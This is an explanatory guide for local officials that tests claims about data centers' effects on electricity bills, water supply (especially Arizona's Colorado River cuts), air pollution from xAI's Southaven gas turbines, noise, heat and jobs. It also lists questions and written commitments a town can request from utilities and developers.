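Arizona's utilities face a similar need to build. APS expects peak demand to grow about 3.4 percent a year for 15 years, mostly because of industry and data centers, and plans to keep using coal until 2038 (Walton 2026, *APS expects sales to double by 2041, plans extending coal use*). At that rate, peak demand would be about 65 percent higher after 15 years. APS can still plan for this growth, so the forecast points more to future expense than to an unavoidable shortage.

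### Whether a local pause can lower bills

One town's moratorium will almost never lower bills across a region. Blocking a 300 MW data center would have reduced PJM's 6,623 MW shortfall by less than 5 percent, and the capacity price would probably have stayed at its cap. SemiAnalysis expected moratoriums to delay three projects nationwide, totaling 2,300 MW. Even if all three had been in PJM, delaying them would have reduced the shortfall by only about a third.

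A developer may also move to the next county and connect to the same grid, leaving regional demand unchanged. Projects approved before a pause usually keep going, so their demand stays in the forecast. PJM has already held its main auction for the year ending in May 2029, so a pause adopted now would not change the price it set.

A moratorium can affect bills more where a town owns its electric utility, because the town's own customers pay for any expansion. Elsewhere, it could help mainly by giving regulators time to finish a large-load tariff before a developer signs a long contract under weaker terms. The council would have to coordinate with regulators, because a utility generally can't refuse a customer merely for being a data center. Commissioner René Lopez cited that duty to serve when he voted for Project Blue's contract (Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC approves TEP energy supply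 agreement, ensures customer protections* (2025)).

Statewide or regional limits on data centers could lower future electricity prices if they cut demand enough. But in places with spare capacity, they could also leave existing customers paying a larger share of fixed costs.

### Questions for the utility

A council can ask its utility to answer these questions in writing before it votes:

- What new lines, substations and power plants would this project require, and who would pay for each?
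- Are any of those costs already in household rates? When would the rest appear?
- Do you buy capacity in a regional market, and how much of your customers' supply is protected from price increases?
- When did you last study what data centers cost to serve, and did their payments cover it?
- What is the project's minimum bill, how long does the contract last, and who pays for equipment that outlives it?
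- How much money must the developer put up before you start building?
- Can you and the developer change the rate without regulators' approval?
- How much of your demand forecast comes from signed contracts, and how much from inquiries that developers may also have made elsewhere?
- What would a typical household pay in five years with the project, and without it?

The last answer should come with its assumptions, including fuel prices and any temporary credits. UniSource customers, for example, are receiving a fuel credit that saves a typical home about $18.50 a month. It ends in December 2026, so their bills could rise in January even if no data center opens. Many states have an office that represents residential customers in rate cases, and the council can ask it to check the utility's figures.

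## Checking the claims about water

A large data center may take a few hundred gallons of water a day or several million. The amount depends mostly on the center's size, the climate and how the center is cooled. Claims about water are harder to check than claims about electric bills because few companies publish figures for individual sites, and those figures often measure different things.

### How cooling uses water

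Heat leaves a data center in two stages. First, air or liquid carries it away from the chips. The liquid usually circulates in a closed loop, so this stage uses almost no water after the first fill. Most of the water use happens in the second stage, when the building releases the heat outdoors. A cooling tower releases heat by evaporating water. A dry cooler blows outdoor air over coils, much like a car radiator, and needs no water.

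Many data centers use dry coolers for most of the year and add evaporative cooling on hot days. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they typically need evaporative cooling for 5 to 15 percent of the year, and for up to 40 percent in hotter climates.

A developer who promises a "closed loop" may be describing only the first stage of the cooling system. One company building a data center in Indiana says its closed-loop system recirculates the same water, but the company has also secured 8 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling in peak heat.

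Cooling without water takes more electricity. According to company disclosures that Han and colleagues collected, water-cooled data centers can use 25 to 35 percent less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. The difference over a whole year can be smaller. One company has two data centers in Nevada, and the one that mostly avoids evaporation uses 6 to 10 percent more electricity for the same computing.

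Data centers' electricity use can increase water use at power plants. Coal, gas and nuclear plants use water, while solar panels and wind turbines need very little. In the Pacific Institute brief *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) report that data centers' indirect water consumption, mainly at power plants, is 2.4 to 12 times their on-site consumption.

By a rough calculation, dry cooling still appears to save water overall. US data centers consume an average of 0.36 liters on site per kilowatt-hour of computing, so the top of that range implies about 4.3 liters elsewhere. If dry cooling raised electricity use by 10 percent, power plants would consume about 0.4 liters more, while a data center that relies on evaporation can consume more than 1 liter on site. But switching to dry cooling would increase demand on the grid on the hottest afternoons, when Arizona's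 utilities have the least capacity to spare.

### Withdrawal, consumption and the hottest day

A data center's water withdrawal is everything it takes from a pipe, well or river, and its consumption is the part that doesn't return to the source, mostly because it evaporates. The median data center in Cooley and Shimabuku's sample consumed 74 percent of what it withdrew, compared with an average of about 12 percent for public water supplies. Most of the water a home uses indoors goes down the drain, and a city can treat it and sometimes reuse it.

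A utility has to size its pipes, pumps and treatment plants for the hottest day, so yearly totals can hide the demand that matters most to it. Han and colleagues estimate that a data center usually uses 3 to 10 times as much water on its peak day as on an average day. For other users combined, the ratio is typically 1.5 to 2.5. Using evaporative cooling only on hot days lowers the yearly total but makes the peak more extreme.

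The table shows how varied the published figures are. The Oregon figure comes from Fortune (2026) and the rest from Han and colleagues.

| Place | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The Dalles, Oregon | 355 million gallons in 2021 | Actual use by Google's data centers |
| West Des Moines, Iowa | Peak month 4.3 times the average | Actual use by one data center, 2022–2025 |
| Prince William Water, Virginia | Peak day 10 times the average | Actual use by the utility's data centers, 2024 |
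| Leesburg, Virginia | About 640,000 gallons a day | Capacity reserved for one campus |
| A planned data center in Wisconsin | 23,000 gallons on an average day, 700,000 at peak | Developer's request |

The data center in West Des Moines uses relatively little water in cool months, but its summer demand made it the utility's largest customer in 2024 and 2025. The utility said in 2022 that it would consider more data centers only if they could significantly reduce their peak use. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for about 6 million gallons a day, and a water official said, "we just don't have the water."

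### Offices and the national total

Industry groups cite a 2024 Virginia study to argue that most data centers use no more water than a large office building. Cooley and Shimabuku compared reported water withdrawals at 65 data centers around the world with figures from a federal survey of buildings. The median data center withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, almost seven times as much as the average large office, and 91 percent of the data centers withdrew more than that average.

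Both findings could be correct. Cooley and Shimabuku's figures come largely from Google and Microsoft, which run very big data centers, while a count of all data centers includes many small ones. The office figures also date from 2012. Even if both findings are correct, the industry's comparison is little help in judging a proposal for a hyperscale data center.

U.S. data centers consumed about 17.4 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, according to EPRI (2025). This is a modeled estimate that originates in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024). Fortune gives a projection of 38 to 73 billion gallons by 2028. The lab's 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), revised the electricity estimates but did not focus on water.

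Han and colleagues project that data centers could consume 60 to 110 billion gallons of water in 2030 if they use it as intensively as they did in 2024. That would be 4 to 7 percent of all the water consumed from US public systems. If efficiency improved by 10 percent a year, consumption could be about half that. These national totals don't show whether a town's water system can supply a particular project.

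### Turning gallons into homes

Developers and opponents both often compare data centers' water use with that of homes. News From The States reports that an acre-foot of water, or 325,851 gallons, supplies three Arizona homes for a year. That is about 298 gallons a day per home. The table applies this figure to Google's data centers in The Dalles.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Use in 2021 | 355 million gallons, or about 1,090 acre-feet |
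| Average day | About 973,000 gallons |
| Equivalent in Arizona homes | About 3,270 |
| Share of the city's water use | About a quarter |
| Peak day, at 2.21 times the average | About 2.1 million gallons |

Engineers measured the 2.21 figure for the part of the water system that includes a large data center. The data center's own peak may be sharper.

The number of homes depends heavily on the assumptions. Iversen (2026), in *Arizona hit hardest by Colorado River cuts*, says an acre-foot supplies one family of four for a year, which would reduce the 3,270 homes to 1,090. If homes consumed only 12 percent of their water, comparing water consumed instead of water withdrawn could multiply the number about sixfold. Arizona homes with lawns and pools probably consume a much larger share.

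The share of local supply is usually more useful, because it shows whether a project is large for the place that has to serve it. The Dalles has about 16,000 people. Central Arizona gets a little more than 300,000 acre-feet of tap water a year from the Colorado River alone, according to *Colorado River Shortage*, an online guide. The data centers in The Dalles would use less than 0.4 percent of that.

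### The cut in Arizona's Colorado River supply

Kris Mayes accurately cited a cut of almost 30 percent when she called for a statewide pause. On August 21, 2026, the Interior Department issued rules that reduce Arizona's Colorado River supply by 760,000 acre-feet a year in 2027 and 2028, which WNYC's *Arizona's taps won't run dry, but water bills will go up* puts at 27 percent. That percentage applies only to Colorado River water, and Arizona also uses groundwater and other rivers.

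The cut falls mainly on the Central Arizona Project, a canal system that carries river water to the Phoenix and Tucson areas and will lose about half its deliveries. News From The States explains that the project is among the first to lose water because it is one of the river's newest users. The canal supplies about 30 percent of Phoenix's water and 70 percent of Tucson's, so if the cut were spread evenly, Phoenix would lose about 15 percent of its total supply and Tucson about 35 percent.

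But the cut is uneven. Most nontribal farms on the canal already lost their deliveries in 2022 because their rights rank below those of cities, according to The San Juan Daily Star. Some communities are better protected. Utah Public Radio's *Phoenix's plan to keep taps flowing despite Colorado River cuts* (2026) reports that the water company EPCOR supplies Anthem with water leased from the Ak-Chin Indian Community. That water won't face the same cuts as the supplies of many nearby cities.

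Phoenix-area water managers expect to maintain supply with groundwater, other rivers and new equipment, but customers will pay more. Iversen reports that the federal government could impose cuts nearly twice as deep after 2028. Mayes is therefore right that water is getting scarcer, though data centers did not cause the shortage on the river.

### The 450 percent forecast

Mayes cited a forecast that data centers' water demand around Phoenix would grow by more than 450 percent. This matches the forecast in *Drained by Data*, a 2025 report by the nonprofit Ceres. The report covers 124 data centers, running or planned, over about six years.

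Phoenix New Times' *Phoenix data center water use could jump 900% in 6 years* gives the two parts of the forecast.

| Yearly use | Starting level | If every planned data center opens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling on site | 385 million gallons (1,180 acre-feet) | 3.7 billion gallons (11,400 acre-feet) | About 860% |
| Power plants and other indirect use | 2.9 billion gallons (8,900 acre-feet) | 14.5 billion gallons (44,500 acre-feet) | 400% |
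| Total | 3.3 billion gallons (10,100 acre-feet) | 18.2 billion gallons (55,900 acre-feet) | About 450% |

Headlines citing 400, 450 and 900 percent can therefore all come from this one report. Nearly 90 percent of the starting total is indirect use, which may not come from the supply that serves Phoenix homes. The percentage increase in cooling water is steep partly because cooling use starts so low. The full 11,400 acre-feet would equal only 1.5 percent of the river water Arizona is losing.

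Sarah Porter, who directs the Kyl Center for Water Policy at Arizona State University, told Phoenix New Times that Ceres should have accounted for power plants needing less water as utilities add renewable energy. Ceres replied that it had acknowledged efficiency gains in its report, and that companies usually ignore their indirect water use. Porter's objection is a good reason to treat the power plant figure as a high estimate. It doesn't affect the forecast for cooling, which depends more on which projects developers build and how they cool them.

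The starting level is also uncertain. The Arizona Republic's *Data centers guzzle Arizona’s water and power. We calculated how much* (2026) cites an estimate by Bluefield Research that data centers across the state took about 10,200 acre-feet from local water systems in 2025. That is almost nine times the 1,180 acre-feet Ceres starts from for cooling alone. Ceres's starting total, 10,100 acre-feet, is close to Bluefield's estimate but is mostly indirect use. Bluefield's statewide coverage probably doesn't explain the gap in direct use, since so many of Arizona's data centers are near Phoenix.

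### Farms and other users

Farms in the Phoenix area use about 580,000 acre-feet of water a year, according to Porter's figures. Data center cooling used about 0.2 percent as much at Ceres's starting level, and would use 2 percent as much if every planned project opened. With indirect use included, the forecast is just under 10 percent of farm use.

Grist calculated that cooling in Ceres's worst case would take less than half a percent of all the water used in the Phoenix area. Porter's farming figure, combined with Grist's estimate that farms use about 35 percent of the area's water, suggests a share closer to 0.7 percent. Industrial water use in the area has stayed level for several years as data centers have arrived, and the largest industrial users are golf courses, power plants and mines.

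These comparisons are less helpful to a city deciding whether to serve a new customer. Three-quarters of the water in Cooley and Shimabuku's sample was drinkable, while farms and golf courses use a lot of undrinkable water. A farm that stops irrigating doesn't automatically free up capacity at a city's treatment plant. Porter also points out that once a city commits water to a data center, it cannot offer that water to another employer later.

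The Arizona cities of Phoenix, Mesa and Avondale already cap water use by industrial customers without a moratorium on data centers. Customers that want more water must buy additional supplies. Large users have provided Mesa with about 7,800 acre-feet this way, though the city would not tell Grist which companies contributed.

### Drinking water in Florida

Gutierrez reports that residents at a hearing in Pasco County, Florida, held signs reading "FL Water for People, Not Data", and that one said Floridians were already competing for drinking water. How much a data center adds to that competition depends on how it is cooled and how much spare capacity the utility has. Water use for evaporative cooling could peak during a drought, when the utility has the least to spare.

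A developer at the same hearing said his data center of nearly 20 MW would use no water for cooling and only about 200,000 gallons for restrooms, less than "a typical coffee shop". He did not say over what period. If he meant a year, it would use about 550 gallons a day, less than two Arizona homes use. A 20 MW data center with average water efficiency would use about 46,000 gallons a day.

The claim is plausible for a building with dry coolers and few employees. The smallest user in Cooley and Shimabuku's sample withdrew only about 270 gallons a day. But the claim leaves out the water consumed by power plants, which could be as much as 200 million gallons a year to supply 20 MW nonstop, at the 4.3 liters per kilowatt-hour calculated earlier. Much of that water would probably not be drinking water, and it might come from another county.

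Residents would also need assurance that the cooling system won't change. An operator could add evaporative cooling later to save electricity or fit in more computers, so the county should make dry cooling a condition of the permit.

### What a town should get in writing

A town can ask for these commitments before it approves a project or agrees to supply water:

- the cooling method at both stages, and the outdoor temperature at which evaporation starts
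- water withdrawn and consumed on an average day, on the hottest day and in each month, for the first phase and the full campus
- the source of the water, and how much of it is drinkable
- the volume and quality of the wastewater
- the extra electricity needed for dry cooling on the hottest day
- an enforceable daily and yearly limit, with lower limits during a drought
- the developer's payment for new pipes, pumps and treatment, even if the project later shrinks or closes
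- public meter readings every month, and the town's approval for any change in cooling

The commitments should also bind future owners and tenants. The developer should state separately how much water it needs for construction, firefighting and the first fill of the cooling system, since a low figure for daily use may leave these out.

Companies often resist publishing water-use figures. Fortune reports that Google funded a lawsuit by The Dalles against a newspaper that had requested the company's water-use data. The city argued that the data was a trade secret. But West Des Moines's utility publishes the monthly water use of its largest customers, including the data center. A utility can agree to keep details of a company's equipment confidential and still report how much water it delivers.

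Without those figures, a council cannot tell from a proposed data center's size how much water it would use. EPRI reports on-site use ranging from 0.1 to 9 liters per kilowatt-hour, so a 50 MW data center could need about 32,000 gallons a day or almost 2.9 million. Missing data also limits conclusions about Phoenix, where Grist asked several companies for their sites' water use and none provided it. Indirect use, through electricity generation, is not much better documented. In a Ceres study of more than 1,400 power plants in seven states, only 194 had reported their water use, according to Latitude Media.

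## Checking the claims about air pollution, noise and heat

Noise and heat from a data center mostly affect people who live close to it, so a town can limit both by controlling where the building goes and what equipment it uses. Air pollution depends more on how the site gets its power. Diesel generators that run a few days a year mainly affect the neighborhood, while gas turbines that run all day can harm people in other states.

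### Backup diesel generators

Many data centers install dozens of large diesel generators to keep running when the grid fails. These emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and fine particles that can cause cancer. The American Lung Association warns in its *SOTA 2026 Data Center Factsheet* (2026) that clusters of generators in Northern Virginia can have permitted emissions comparable to those of small power plants. But permitted emissions are the most an operator may release, and generators that run only for tests and outages usually release far less.

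Federal rules have generally let operators run an emergency generator for up to 100 hours a year, or about 1 percent of the year, for testing and maintenance, and without limit during a real outage. Operators sometimes also run generators when the grid is short of power. If shortages become more common, past running hours will be a poor guide to future pollution.

Developers can offer cleaner generators. Tier 4 engines, the strictest federal class, may emit roughly a tenth as much nitrogen oxide as the Tier 2 engines that emergency rules usually allow. Their catalysts have to warm up before they work, so they reduce emissions less in a short test than in a long outage.

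Air monitors can show whether many generators together cause a problem. Virginia DEQ's *Data Center Air Quality Analysis* (2026) covers seven sensors in Loudoun County that track carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. The agency compares some of the readings with those of a regulatory monitor, which helps catch sensors that read too high or too low.

### The gas turbines that power Colossus 2

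Colossus 2, in Memphis, is the best-studied data center with its own gas turbines. It is run by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX. Its power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the company had 69 trailer-mounted gas turbines by late July 2026. Only 14 had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to remove most of the nitrogen oxides from exhaust.

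Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, compared satellite readings around the turbines with readings from the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025. They subtracted the readings for a surrounding area to account for regional changes. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide within 3 miles rose by about 49 percent. This was the most unusual increase at any of 656 US urban locations since 2020.

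The increase appears to have come from the turbines, because it grew as the company added more of them and it extended downwind. Two other power plants in the area could not have caused it unless they had emitted about 75 times as much as they did. About 116,000 people live where the increase was largest. Two-thirds of them are in Tennessee, and 76 percent are Black.

The satellite readings do not show whether nitrogen dioxide exceeded the federal health limit. The limit applies to air near the ground, while a satellite measures the gas through several miles of atmosphere. The nearest recently active regulatory monitor was about 16 miles from the turbines, outside the affected area.

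### Estimating the deaths

Researchers estimate deaths with models of how much the turbines emit, how the exhaust spreads and forms fine particles, and how those particles affect death rates. Qiang and colleagues estimated that 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour would cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, which they valued at $49 million. A more recent estimate of how deadly the particles are raises the result to 8.5 deaths a year. Neither figure includes asthma, ozone or the particles that come directly from the turbines.

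The amount of pollution is also uncertain. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) estimate 870 kilograms an hour after February, about four times the lower figure. They tested their satellite method on seven power plants that report their emissions, found that it gave results that were too low, and multiplied their results by 1.78 to correct for this. Without the correction, their estimate would be about 490 kilograms an hour, still more than double the lower figure.

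Qiang and colleagues instead combined the turbines' running time with emission rates for each model. Gas deliveries to the site support their estimate, but that check also relies on tests of similar turbines, so it could miss turbines that emit more than expected. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the higher estimate implies about 18 deaths a year.

Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) estimates that the 41 permanent turbines xAI plans to build in Southaven would cause $30 million to $44 million in health damage a year. The center commissioned the study and represents the NAACP in a lawsuit against xAI. The total is close to the $49 million for the temporary turbines, but it includes more kinds of harm, such as asthma and heart attacks. The similar totals therefore don't mean that the permanent plant,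 where every turbine would have SCR, would be nearly as dirty.

### Smaller effects at Colossus 1

Researchers at the University of Memphis found much less pollution from xAI's first data center in the city. They calculated from the company's reported emissions that its turbines would raise fine particle levels by about 1 percent in two neighborhoods where levels were already above the national limit. Satellite data showed no significant change in fine particles after the data center opened, according to The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*.

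Two days of air tests in June 2025 broadly matched the model. The city called its tests that month "definitive and reassuring", the Memphis Flyer reported. A critic quoted by MLK50 objected that tests won't detect higher pollution if the wind carries it elsewhere.

Averages can also hide short spikes. A University of Tennessee analysis for TIME found that average nitrogen dioxide levels in South Memphis rose only 3 percent, but peak levels rose 79 percent right around the data center and 9 percent in nearby Boxtown. This does not contradict the University of Memphis result, which covered fine particles in neighborhoods at least 2.5 miles away.

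Residents have since put up their own monitors, and News From The States reports that the monitors regularly show pollution above federal standards. South Memphis also has a refinery and other power plants, so these readings alone cannot show how much of the pollution comes from xAI.

### The NAACP's lawsuit

In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the Southaven turbines did not need air permits. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. The US Environmental Protection Agency restated in January 2026 that such turbines do need permits, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*.

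The NAACP sued in April, alleging that xAI had installed 27 turbines without permits. The group wants the court to order pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. It later asked for an emergency order to stop the pollution while the case continued (Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*). The Justice Department and Mississippi's governor sided with xAI (Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, 2026).

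On October 19, the court rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The case can proceed, but the judge has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

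Mississippi had meanwhile agreed with xAI on a schedule for removing the temporary turbines, starting on August 18. *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that the schedule let some run up to five months past their original deadline. Environmental groups told the Memphis Flyer that this would allow another year of illegal pollution. Under a September amendment, most turbines without SCR pollution controls can stay until dates between March and July 2027, but permission for those with SCR ends in December 2026, so the cleanest turbines may leave first.

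### Cleaner turbines and grid power

There is strong evidence that selective catalytic reduction (SCR) reduces turbine pollution. Qiang and colleagues estimate that adding it to every turbine that lacks it would prevent 88 percent of the deaths in their model. In tests at a data center in Abilene, Texas, turbines with SCR emitted about 0.02 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour. Qiang and colleagues estimate 0.46 kilograms for the Southaven turbines without SCR.

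Federal rules still allow new temporary gas turbines to emit nitrogen oxides at up to 25 parts per million, while the permit for Southaven's permanent plant allows 2. On a new turbine, selective catalytic reduction (SCR) takes about 9 to 10 years to prevent enough harm to justify its cost, so a company renting turbines for a year has little reason to install it. A state that counts only the harm within its borders also has little reason to require it, since more than 80 percent of the modeled deaths from Southaven's emissions are outside Mississippi.

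Developers can also promise to use grid power, as SpaceX has for Colossus 3 in Arizona. This spares the neighbors most of the exhaust, but power plants elsewhere may burn more fuel. Per megawatt-hour, nitrogen oxides from the Southaven turbines do about 3.6 times as much harm as those from the regional grid. When the researchers also counted sulfur dioxide and fine particles, the turbines and the grid did about equal harm because the grid still uses coal. Turbines with SCR would do less harm than the grid.

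### How noise travels

Most of a data center's steady noise comes from fans and other cooling equipment that run day and night. Generators add noise during tests and outages, and on-site turbines can add it around the clock.

The decibel scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy. Most people hear that increase as roughly twice as loud. In open air, sound from a single source drops about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles.

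If one bank of cooling fans produces 75 decibels at 100 feet, ten identical banks together would be 10 decibels louder. The table treats the ten banks as a single source and does not account for wind, walls or hills.

| Distance | One bank of fans | Ten banks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 feet | 65 decibels | 75 decibels |
| 600 feet | 59 decibels | 69 decibels |
| 1,200 feet | 53 decibels | 63 decibels |
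| Half a mile | 47 decibels | 57 decibels |

If the town's nighttime limit were 55 decibels, one bank would meet it at 1,000 feet, but ten banks would have to be about 3,200 feet away. A large campus may therefore need a longer setback than a small data center.

The complaints in Southaven show that noise can be a problem at such distances. Homes are half a mile from the power plant, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Residents who filed a separate class action say that nearly constant noise disrupts their sleep and lowers their property values. xAI and SpaceX asked the court to throw out several of the claims, which they said rest on "flawed legal theories" (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*).

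A council considering a project can ask for decibel readings instead of relying only on complaints. It can request readings taken near a data center with similar equipment, since turbines and fans sound different, and at night with all the cooling equipment running. At night there is less traffic to mask the noise, and cool air near the ground can bend sound back down toward homes.

### The hum that ordinary limits can miss

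The federal government sets no general limit on the noise a data center makes in a neighborhood, so the rules are mostly local. Many ordinances use A-weighted decibels (dBA), a scale that gives less weight to low-pitched sound because people hear it less well. A 70-decibel hum at 63 hertz, a deep bass note, measures only about 44 dBA, so it would easily pass a 55 dBA limit even though neighbors could hear it.

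Low-pitched sound also passes through walls and windows more easily than high-pitched sound, and air absorbs less of it over long distances, so the sound reaching a distant bedroom may be mostly hum. To limit the hum, a town can add a limit in C-weighted decibels, which count low-pitched sound almost fully, or set separate limits for different frequencies. The City of Savannah included low-frequency sound among the reasons for its moratorium and ordered a study of noise limits, setbacks and buffers.

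Developers often offer sound walls, which typically reduce noise by 5 to 10 decibels along highways. A 10-decibel reduction would make ten banks of fans about as loud as one. Walls block a low hum less effectively because its long sound waves bend over the top. Quieter fans and enclosures reduce noise at its source, so they also help people who live uphill or on upper floors. A town can require new measurements after the data center opens and make the operator fix any violation.

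### The Arizona study behind "four degrees"

Air-cooled data centers blow out air 14 to 25 degrees Fahrenheit warmer than the surrounding air. Kris Mayes cited warming of up to four degrees in nearby neighborhoods.

Her figure comes from Arizona State University researchers who studied four data centers around Phoenix, from a 36 MW building in Mesa to a 169 MW campus in Chandler. Between June 18 and October 25, 2025, they drove cars fitted with temperature sensors upwind and downwind of each site at the same time. Downwind air was typically 1.3 to 1.6 degrees warmer, and the largest difference was four degrees, according to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026).

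The researchers detected the extra heat up to a third of a mile away. Construction Dive described increases of 1.3 to 4 degrees at that distance, but the largest increases were probably closer, because the researchers found no effect any farther out.

ASU News does not give results by time of day. Warmer nights can be especially harmful in Phoenix because people and buildings have less chance to cool down. The researchers plan to measure at more times and in more kinds of weather. They have not yet studied a site as large as the 257 MW data center under construction in Ahwatukee, which could release more heat than any of the four they studied.

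A study led by the University of Cambridge reported a larger and wider effect, with an average increase of 3.6 degrees around more than 6,000 data centers worldwide and some warming up to 6.2 miles away, according to Fortune (2026). But the study used satellite measurements of the land surface, which can be much hotter than the air. Replacing a field with a roof and a parking lot warms the surface even if the building contains no computers. The Arizona measurements are better evidence of what neighbors feel.

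The Uptime Institute, an industry group, says waste heat currently contributes very little to local warming, though it expects the amount to grow. Even if that is true for a whole city, a nearby street may still be noticeably warmer. In Phoenix, one extra degree is enough to increase air conditioning use across a neighborhood, according to ASU News.

No general federal rule limits how much a data center may warm the air around it. The Arizona researchers suggest better cooling equipment, changes to site design, and parks or greenbelts as buffers, but they still need to model how well these would work. Evaporative cooling warms the air less but uses more water. *Data Center Waste Heat Recovery* (Spencer, 2026) describes how some data centers send their heat to nearby buildings. This is less useful in Phoenix in July, when few buildings need heating.

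### What zoning can handle

Noise and heat depend mainly on siting. A fixed setback is simple to enforce, but one long enough for a large campus could rule out most sites in a built-up town. With a noise limit at the neighbor's property line, the developer can choose between more distance and quieter equipment. Heat is harder to limit this way because readings vary with wind and weather, so rules on setbacks and the position of exhaust fans are more practical.

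Zoning rules can also reduce pollution from backup generators by keeping them away from homes and schools and limiting when operators test them. These rules could require:

- daytime and nighttime noise limits that include low-pitched sound
- a noise forecast for the full campus, followed by measurements after each phase opens
- space between cooling exhaust and homes, especially downwind
- daytime generator tests, a few machines at a time, with public records of the hours each one ran
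- separate approval for any power plant that runs when the grid is working

Setbacks offer much less protection from the exhaust of gas turbines that run full-time. In the Southaven model, about half the deaths occur more than 90 miles away. Depending on state law, a town may be able to refuse an on-site power plant or require selective catalytic reduction (SCR) as a condition of approval. Protecting people farther away requires state or federal emission limits that also apply to turbines on trailers.

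## Checking the claims about jobs and tax revenue

A large data center usually brings hundreds or thousands of construction jobs for a few years, then a few dozen to a few hundred permanent ones. It may also pay a great deal of local tax, which is usually a better reason to approve it than the jobs. How much a town collects depends on what its state allows it to tax and on any exemptions.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

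The most thorough official review is a 2024 study by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's nonpartisan research agency. GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026) reports that JLARC found data centers supported about 74,000 jobs a year in the state, 59,000 in construction and 15,000 in operations. One building takes about 12 to 18 months to build. A typical finished building of 250,000 square feet employs about 50 people, roughly half of them contract workers.

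Other estimates vary with the size of the project. Lightcast's *Data Centers and the Local Workforce* (2026) gives ranges from several economic reports, and Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets* describes a $2.5 billion Meta campus in Nebraska.

| Project or estimate | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia (JLARC, in GMU CARE) | Up to 1,500 at one site | About 50 per building |
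| Range across reports (Lightcast) | 1,000 to 10,000 | 50 to 400 |
| Meta campus in Papillion, Nebraska (Bahar and Wright) | More than 1,300 at peak | More than 300 |
| Mill project in Jay, Maine (governor's estimate) | More than 800 | At least 100 |
| Colossus 3, Arizona (developer's estimate) | 5,500 | 1,000 |

The consulting firm Chmura cites a study that found 0.7 to 2 workers per megawatt at the peak of construction, so a 300 MW data center would need about 210 to 600. The 6,000 MW Colossus 3 falls within that range, at 0.9 construction jobs per megawatt, but it would have only one permanent job for every 6 MW.

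The lowest national count comes from Food & Water Watch, which opposes the industry. Its *New Research Debunks Data Center Industry Job Claims* (2026) estimates that as few as 23,000 people held permanent data center jobs across the country in 2024. JLARC's figures would put nearly two-thirds of those jobs in Virginia alone, which is hard to believe, so the two counts probably use different definitions of a job.

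### How industry estimates get larger

Many industry studies use an input-output model, which starts with a project's spending and the jobs on its site. It then adds indirect jobs at suppliers and induced jobs at the shops and restaurants where all these workers spend their pay. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that the total can therefore be much larger than the number of people the project employs.

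*Data Center Benefits*, published by the construction trade group AGC, cites an Ohio study with a jobs multiplier of 2.27, meaning 227 total jobs for every 100 direct jobs. According to the study, one mid-sized project accounts for nearly 9,700 construction jobs. If that figure already includes the multiplier, about 4,300 of those jobs would be direct.

In *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, the economist Michael Hicks points out that these models count gross jobs, as if nobody hired by a data center would otherwise have worked in the area. If an electrician leaves a hospital project for a data center, the model counts a new job even though the county has the same number of electricians at work. The results also depend on how much of the project's spending stays in the area, and developers usually buy their servers elsewhere.

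### What happened after data centers opened

Hicks compared how employment changed in Texas counties after data centers opened with how it changed in other counties. Each opening added about 195 jobs in commercial building construction. But he found no statistically significant gain in the broader information industry, where growth in data processing appeared to replace jobs in other branches such as telecommunications.

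*Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) found larger effects nationwide. Employment rose by about 0.9 percent in the first three years after a county's first data center opened, and by roughly 3.5 percent in the longer term. The gain was about 4.1 percent in metropolitan counties and negligible in less populous ones. Cities already have the contractors, suppliers and skilled workers that a data center needs, so more of its spending stays there.

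A 4.1 percent gain would mean 8,200 jobs in a county with 200,000 jobs, which is hard to attribute to a building with 50 employees. Some of these counties later attracted more data centers, and others may have been about to grow anyway, since developers look for places with good infrastructure and a strong economy. In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the bias from developers' choice of locations by using older features, such as distance to long-haul fiber lines, to predict where data centers would go. They still found gains in total employment, and the construction gains were strongest in the early years.

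In a May 2026 draft, Bahar and Wright estimated that a first large data center added about 4,400 private jobs in a typical county after six years, including 500 in the information sector. They later doubled the number of facilities in their data to about 1,500 and added 52 projects that developers had announced and then canceled. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* gives the revised estimate as roughly 100 to 200 jobs, based on growth in data processing and telecommunications, and reports no change in wages.

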